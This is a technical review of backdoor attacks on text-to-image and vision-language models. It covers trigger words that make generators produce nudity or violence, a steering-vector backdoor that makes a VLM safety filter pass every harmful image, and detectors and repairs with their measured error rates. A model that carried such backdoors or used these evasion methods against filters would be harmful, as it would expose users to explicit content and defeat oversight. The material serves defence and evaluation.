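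Text filters did worse in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Seven of them, including commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Alibaba, had average accuracies between 53% and 65%, while Yang and colleagues' own method reached 92.45%. The threshold explains part of the gap for at least one service. OpenAI's filter had an accuracy of 61.78% but an AUROC of 91.03%, which means it scored a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one about 91% of the time. A better threshold could have separated the two groups much more accurately, but no threshold would help with a triggered prompt that is harmless in itself.

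### How many triggered images would reach the user?

A simple calculation combines the attack success rate (ASR) with a filter's recall:

share that reaches the user = ASR × (1 − recall)

At an ASR of 90%, close to the result for nudity on FLUX.1 with everyday captions, 900 of 1,000 triggered images would be explicit. A filter with a recall of 52.25%, the figure in the first row of Muneer and Woo's comparison, would block about 470 of them and let 430 through. Their own filter, with a recall of 92.89%, would let about 64 through.

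The more images a user generates, the more likely they are to see an explicit one. If each image has a 43% chance of being explicit and getting past the filter, a user who generates four has an 89% chance of seeing at least one explicit image. The better filter lowers this to about 23%. Even a filter with recall above 90% can therefore leave a considerable risk for someone who keeps using a prompt that contains the trigger.

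The old Stable Diffusion checker would hardly change how often a backdoor succeeds in showing users violent images. If 900 of 1,000 triggered images are violent and the checker flags none of them, all 900 reach the user.

These numbers assume that the filter recognises explicit images equally often whether or not a backdoor produced them. It may recognise backdoored images more often or less often. Some attacks, such as Lapid and Dubin's, make the model reproduce a single explicit picture. A filter would then probably block nearly all of the triggered images or almost none, depending on how it scores that picture. Other attacks add nudity to whatever scene the user described. An embedding of the whole picture might reflect the nudity less strongly than if the picture showed nothing else. Rando and colleagues suggest dividing images into parts and checking each part separately.

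The assumption is especially doubtful for Muneer and Woo's filter because it reads the prompt together with the image. Its training data had 500,000 safe pairs and 500,000 unsafe ones, and nearly all the unsafe images came from unsafe prompts. A backdoor pairs a harmless prompt with an explicit image, a combination that was rare in that data. The filter's recall on such pairs could be well below 92.89%.

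The figure for four images is also calculated as if the images were independent, although images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

The main study has no measured result to replace this estimate. Briglia and colleagues used NudeNet and InstructBLIP to measure what the images contained, but did not report how many a shipped checker would have blocked. InstructBLIP's yes answers can't supply that number, because a checker may use different criteria. Running several common checkers on the same clean and triggered images would provide it, and would also show how often each checker blocks the clean ones.

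### The claim about commercial filters

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the CVPR 2026 paper whose poisoned captions are accurate, claims that its attack evades "commercial content filters". The importance of this claim depends on whether the filters checked training images, prompts or generated images, but the abstract doesn't specify this or identify the filters.

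The attack keeps training images and prompts looking ordinary, so if the filters checked either one, the result is unsurprising and the filters could be working as intended.

Evading a filter on finished pictures would be much more worrying, because the explicit content is visible in the image. To support such a claim, researchers would need to name the filter and its settings, and report the share it blocked of both triggered images and explicit images from a clean model. If it missed just as large a share of the clean model's images, the evasion would be due to a weak filter rather than the backdoor.

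### A filter with its own backdoor

Some services ask a vision-language model whether an image is harmful, but that model can contain a backdoor too. Briglia and colleagues added their gate and steering vector to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. They calculated the vector from 50 harmful and 50 harmless images, each paired with the same question. The gate responded to an ordinary word in the question.

They then tested both models on two collections of 9,000 and 10,631 harmful images. Both models classified every image as harmless when the question contained the trigger, and recognised harmful images as accurately as before the change when it didn't. This 100% failure rate includes any images that the unaltered models would also have missed, but a service relying on either model would have no working filter while the trigger was present.

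How an attacker could exploit this depends on who writes the question. In many filters, the operator would write one question and use it for every image. If that question happened to contain the trigger, the filter would pass every image, and a test with a few known harmful images would reveal the fault. The test needs to use the live service's exact wording, because different wording might omit the trigger and make the filter appear to work.

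The risk is greater if the question put to the filter includes the user's prompt, because a trigger in the prompt could disable the filter for that image alone. The operator's routine tests would not detect this. Leaving out the prompt prevents this attack, but it also removes context that can help the filter judge an image. It is not a complete defence, because other researchers have built backdoors for such models that respond to marks in the picture.

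Conventional checkers also need to come from a trusted source. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the checker is a folder in the same package as the generator, so someone who downloads the package from a stranger also gets the stranger's copy of the checker. The base version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 has no such folder, so a modified copy without one would not look suspicious. Operators are better protected if they get the checker separately from a supplier they trust and test it on known examples of both nudity and violence.

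## How can a backdoored model be detected or repaired?

Backdoor detectors look for signs that a trigger produced an image, whereas image checkers judge the image by its content. The best published detectors catch most triggered prompts in laboratory tests, but they also flag roughly one clean prompt in ten, and researchers have tested them mainly on targets such as cats, patches and painting styles. Replacing suspect parts of a model with verified copies is more dependable, where such copies exist.

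### Comparing the picture with the prompt

A customer of a hosted image service sees only prompts and pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *BlackMirror* that measuring how well each picture fits its prompt misses backdoors that change only one thing. When BadT2I turned dogs into cats, the average CLIP similarity between prompt and picture fell only from 0.321 to 0.305. An earlier detector, UFID, generates pictures from several variations of a prompt and raises an alarm if they look too much alike. It can catch a backdoor that always returns the same picture, but it misses backdoors where the prompt still determines most of the scene.

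Li and colleagues' detector, BlackMirror, compares the objects in a prompt with those in the generated picture. A language model lists the prompt's objects. A vision-language model lists the picture's objects several times, and the detector keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. If the prompt is "a dog under an umbrella" and the picture shows a cat under an umbrella beside a tree, the umbrella matches, the dog is missing, and the cat and the tree are new.

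Clean models also add trees that nobody asked for, so BlackMirror then checks which differences persist. It randomly removes matching objects, such as the umbrella, from the prompt, which should leave the trigger in place, and generates five new pictures. The vision-language model answers whether each picture contains a cat, and the detector converts the model's scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability:

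s = exp(ℓ_yes) / ( exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no) )

BlackMirror averages s over the five pictures for a new object, and 1 − s for a missing one. It flags the prompt if the largest average exceeds 0.999. If a backdoor added the cat, the cat should keep appearing, while the tree probably won't. Without this step, the detector flagged 93% of clean prompts.

Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror on eight combinations of attack and target in Stable Diffusion 1.5. On average, it detected 95.4% of the images in which the backdoor had worked and flagged 15.1% of the clean ones. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 28.1%. For object swaps, the paper reports a rate below 5% in its text, but 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit in its table. Judging by the percentages, each rate appears to come from only 25 to 32 clean images, so the true rate could be about 12% even where the measured rate was 0%. With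 a second set of targets, the average detection rate was 90.1% and the false-alarm rate 11.0%, but BlackMirror caught only 52% of cases when BadT2I replaced motorbikes with bikes.

None of the named targets was nudity or violence, and BlackMirror might miss nudity altogether. It is instructed to treat two descriptions as the same if one is a subset of the other, so a picture of a nude woman could match a prompt that asked for a woman. A weapon would be easier to detect because it is a new object. Adding a direct question about nudity would be simple. BlackMirror would then do part of an image checker's job, but its repeated test could also help show whether something in the prompt kept causing the nudity.

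### Looking inside the model

People who run the model themselves can monitor its internal activity. *T2IShield* (2024) uses attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the picture draws on each token. With some backdoors, a trigger makes the maps of different tokens unusually similar. This similarity mainly indicates attacks that replace the whole scene.

Wang and colleagues developed Dynamic Attention Analysis, or DAA, which tracks how the maps change during generation. The text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the marker's embedding summarises the prompt. Normally, attention moves quickly from this marker to particular words. With a trigger, it moves more slowly. The simpler version of DAA measures the difference as

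D = Σ_t ( ‖M_end(t+1) − M_end(t)‖ − average over i of ‖M_i(t+1) − M_i(t)‖ )

M_end(t) is the marker's attention map at step t, and M_i(t) is the map of another token i. The sum covers a few early steps, and the prompt is flagged if the value is low. A more complex version also models how the maps influence one another. This version needs only six denoising steps, so it can block a suspicious prompt before the image is finished.

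Wang and colleagues tested the detector against five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report the AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The elaborate version of the detector scored above 97% on Rickrolling the Artist, VillanDiffusion and the syntax-triggered IBA, but 80.2% on EvilEdit and 61.3% on BadT2I. Its average was 87.7%.

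Wang and colleagues report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.5%, but they give no false-alarm rate. For IBA, F1 was only 66.7% despite the high AUC, so the alarm threshold was poorly suited to that attack. They had set the threshold using examples of known backdoors, which a real defender may not have. Among the targets they describe in words, the closest to violence is a man hunting with a rifle.

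They also tried to evade DAA by changing EvilEdit to ignore the end marker when altering the model. This lowered DAA's AUC only from 86.0% to 82.8%, while the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%.

A detector called NaviT2I measures how much each word affects the denoiser. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, a paper from the 2025 computer-vision conference ICCV, blank out one word at a time and calculate

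V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖E(c) − E(c_k)‖

Here c is the full prompt and c_k is the prompt without word k. The numerator δ is the change in the denoiser's neuron activations when word k is removed, and the denominator is the change in the text embedding. A word may be a trigger if removing it changes the activations far more than the change in the embedding would suggest. The prompt's score is the largest V divided by the average of the V values below the 75th percentile. If six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, that average is 1.0 and the score is 4.

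The detector NaviT2I uses only the first denoising step, because the prompt has most of its influence while the image is still nearly all noise. Zhai and colleagues tested this by switching between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through generation. The final picture followed the earlier prompt, even when that prompt had controlled fewer steps. For a typical caption, NaviT2I runs the denoiser about seven times, compared with 50 for a full picture.

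Across eight versions of known attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, detection had an average AUC of 96.3% and an average accuracy of 89.3%. EvilEdit was the hardest to detect, with an accuracy of 71.7%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the only attack tested was Rickrolling the Artist. The AUC was 99.9% when the backdoor replaced the whole prompt, but 82.8% when it added an attribute, which is closer to adding nudity to a user's scene. Nudity and violence are not named as targets in the main experiments.

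Zhai and colleagues set the detection threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. If the scores follow the bell curve they assume, about 11.5% of clean prompts lie above the threshold and cause false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers.

Li and colleagues published this comparison of four detectors, including their own:

| Detector | What it examines | Triggered cases detected | Clean cases flagged |
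|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Attention maps | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| UFID | Similarity between pictures | 79.6% | 48.8% |
| NaviT2I | Neuron activations | 84.8% | 9.3% |
| BlackMirror | Objects in prompt and picture | 95.4% | 15.1% |

### Changing the prompt before generation

A defender can also try to destroy the trigger without detecting it. Text normalisation replaces look-alike letters with the usual ones and deletes invisible characters. It would stop the Cyrillic trigger that Briglia and colleagues used for image generation. This requires a separate table of look-alikes, because standard Unicode normalisation treats Cyrillic and Latin letters as different and leaves both unchanged. The defender can apply the table only to words that mix alphabets, to avoid damaging prompts in Russian.

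*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) makes small random changes to the prompt. It may replace a word with a synonym, translate one word so that "white cat" becomes "white gato", or drop a letter from "beautiful". The model can usually still follow the prompt, but the changes may remove the tokens that formed the trigger. According to Wang and colleagues, this method is very effective at stopping backdoors from activating but can't identify which prompts contained a trigger. One of the proposed changes swaps ordinary letters for look-alikes, which could accidentally insert a trigger if the backdoor uses a look-alike character as its trigger.

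*PEPPER* (2025) reports that backdoors often still work after simple synonym replacement in the prompt, but weaken when prompts are long and detailed. Its method therefore rewrites the whole prompt, using words that are more distant in meaning but should still produce a similar picture, and adds unobtrusive details. The user gets a picture based on a slightly different description from the one they wrote, which may be acceptable in a casual app but not for someone who chose every word deliberately.

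A trigger defined by meaning, as in SemBD by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, is harder to remove because any faithful paraphrase preserves it. Rewriting the prompt enough to avoid it could change what the user asked for.

### Removing the backdoor

For image classifiers, some defences search for an unknown trigger and then retrain the network to ignore it. Zhai and colleagues consider this difficult for text-to-image models because there are many possible texts and the backdoor could be in any of several components. Testing each of the about 49,000 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary is feasible, but there are about 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens.

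Repair is easier once somebody knows the trigger. *T2IShield* includes methods for locating the trigger in a suspicious prompt and reducing its effect. The spatial attention unlearning method of Jha and colleagues is designed for a defender who already knows the trigger. It suits an operator who has traced a complaint to a particular prompt, but not someone who has just downloaded a model and has no reason to suspect any word.

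A repair may be incomplete even when the trigger is known. A defender who removes the link between one word and the backdoor's output also has to test related words, which may still activate the backdoor. The test of EvilEdit suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is not a reliable repair either.

Replacing a component avoids these problems because the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The defender can replace an altered text encoder or altered code with the developer's original version. This doesn't work when the altered component is also what makes the model worth using, such as a denoiser fine-tuned for a particular art style. A clean copy of that denoiser may not exist.

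### Can a reviewer find a backdoor in the code?

A backdoor in a model's code is difficult to recognise, even though anyone who opens the right file can see it. Briglia and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, to review four code files, one clean and one backdoored for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor changed about 1% to 1.5% of each backdoored file and matched its coding style.

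The reviewers first had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred for each model, with no warning about security. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten chose the backdoored version of BLIP. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One reviewer found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several reviewers reported harmless code as suspicious.

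One success among 14 reviewers is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 31%. The time limit made the task harder than a careful audit, but the reviewers had the important advantage of being given the relevant files instead of having to find them in a whole repository. An automatic line-by-line comparison with the developer's official file would show a defender exactly where to look, but it is less useful when a model has a new design and no official version exists.

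### Detecting the steering vector at work

Briglia and colleagues also built a detector for their own attack. A model's internal representation normally changes gradually from layer to layer, while a steering vector causes a sudden shift. For each input x, the detector calculates the cosine similarity between consecutive layers:

ψ(x) = [ cos(φ₀, φ₁), cos(φ₁, φ₂), …, cos(φ_{L−1}, φ_L) ]

Here φ₀ to φ_L are the representations at successive layers. The researchers trained an isolation forest, an algorithm for finding unusual data, using only the lists from clean inputs. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values, and it takes many fewer splits to separate an unusual input from the rest than a typical one.

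The detector was tested on two backdoors. The first made BLIP, used here for image search, return more images of a chosen gender. The detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered searches (92.4%) and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. The second made Qwen3-VL refuse to answer questions about images. The detector caught all 500 triggered questions and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones.

For Qwen3-VL, they also traced each alarm to the word that contributed most to it. That word was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, and removing it ended the alarm in 491. A detector that works this well could give an operator the trigger needed for a repair, but only after somebody has used the trigger, so it can't show before deployment that a model has no backdoor.

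The researchers did not test the detector on Stable Diffusion or FLUX, although their image backdoors use the same kind of steering vector. Strong steering, such as they used on FLUX.1, should cause a larger shift than weak steering, but how easy the shift is to detect also depends on how much the text encoder's layers normally differ. The detection rates for BLIP and Qwen3-VL therefore don't show how well the detector would work on image generators.

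### How many alarms would be genuine?

If triggers are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts and one in 10,000 contains a trigger. That makes 100 triggered prompts and 999,900 clean ones. At the detection and false-alarm rates measured on BLIP, the numbers would be:

- genuine alarms: 100 × 0.924 ≈ 92
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.0993 ≈ 99,290

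Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be genuine. At the rates for Qwen3-VL, it would be about one in 260. At BLIP's detection rate, half of the alarms would be genuine only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.009%, or one clean prompt in 10,800. BlackMirror's and NaviT2I's false-alarm rates are also far above that. At their averages in the comparison above, about one BlackMirror alarm in 1,600 and one NaviT2I alarm in 1,100 would be genuine.

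An operator therefore can't just block every flagged prompt or ask people to investigate each one. The operator can instead remove the suspicious word, generate the picture again and run an image checker on the result. A false alarm then only uses some computing time and perhaps removes a detail from the picture. The operator can also count how many alarms each word causes. If the same rare string causes 92 alarms, it will stand out even among 99,000 false ones, as long as those are spread over many different words.

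### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Reports of "malicious models" on sharing sites can mean either malware or backdoors. Malware in a model file runs unwanted code on the user's computer, for example to steal passwords, while a backdoored image generator may leave the computer unharmed and only produce the wrong picture. Cases of malware are not evidence of hidden image triggers, and a malware scanner would probably not flag weights that turn a trigger into nudity, or a gate made of ordinary arithmetic.

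Briglia and colleagues mention one real incident, in which attackers compromised LiteLLM, a software package that connects applications to language models. The incident supports their assumption that attackers can tamper with trusted AI software, but it did not involve an image generator with a trigger for nudity or violence.

In the experiments that did involve such triggers, the researchers had made the backdoored models themselves. The experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not how many public models, adapters or datasets contain a backdoor. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because someone who gets an explicit picture from an ordinary prompt will probably take it for a normal mistake, which clean models also make. To confirm a backdoor, an investigator would need the suspect files, the trigger and a clean copy of the model for comparison.

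### Checks before adopting a model

It makes sense for someone adopting a third-party model to run checks that can rule out a whole route of attack before running statistical tests.

1. Download the weights from the original developer and compare each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the published one. This detects later tampering, but not a backdoor that was already in the developer's own model or training data. A stranger's modified version has no original to match.
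2. Run the model with the official code, and compare any custom code with it line by line. This includes packages that promise a faster version of a model, because Briglia and colleagues point out that installing one can also install an altered model definition. The check does not cover backdoors in the weights.
3. Replace standard components, especially the text encoders, with verified copies. A customised denoiser, adapter or ControlNet can still contain a backdoor.
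4. Compare the model with a clean version on the same prompts and starting noise, including innocent prompts close to nudity or violence. This can reveal side effects of altered weights. It can't reveal a gate that changes nothing until the trigger appears.
5. Normalise look-alike and invisible characters in every prompt. Triggers made of ordinary words, sentence structure or meaning will still get through, as will marks in a guide image.
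6. Run a separately obtained image checker that covers both nudity and violence. Some bad images will still get past it.
7. Keep records of flagged images and their prompts, and use a backdoor detector to look for words that recur. This can uncover a trigger that people use repeatedly, but only after the model has begun to produce the target.
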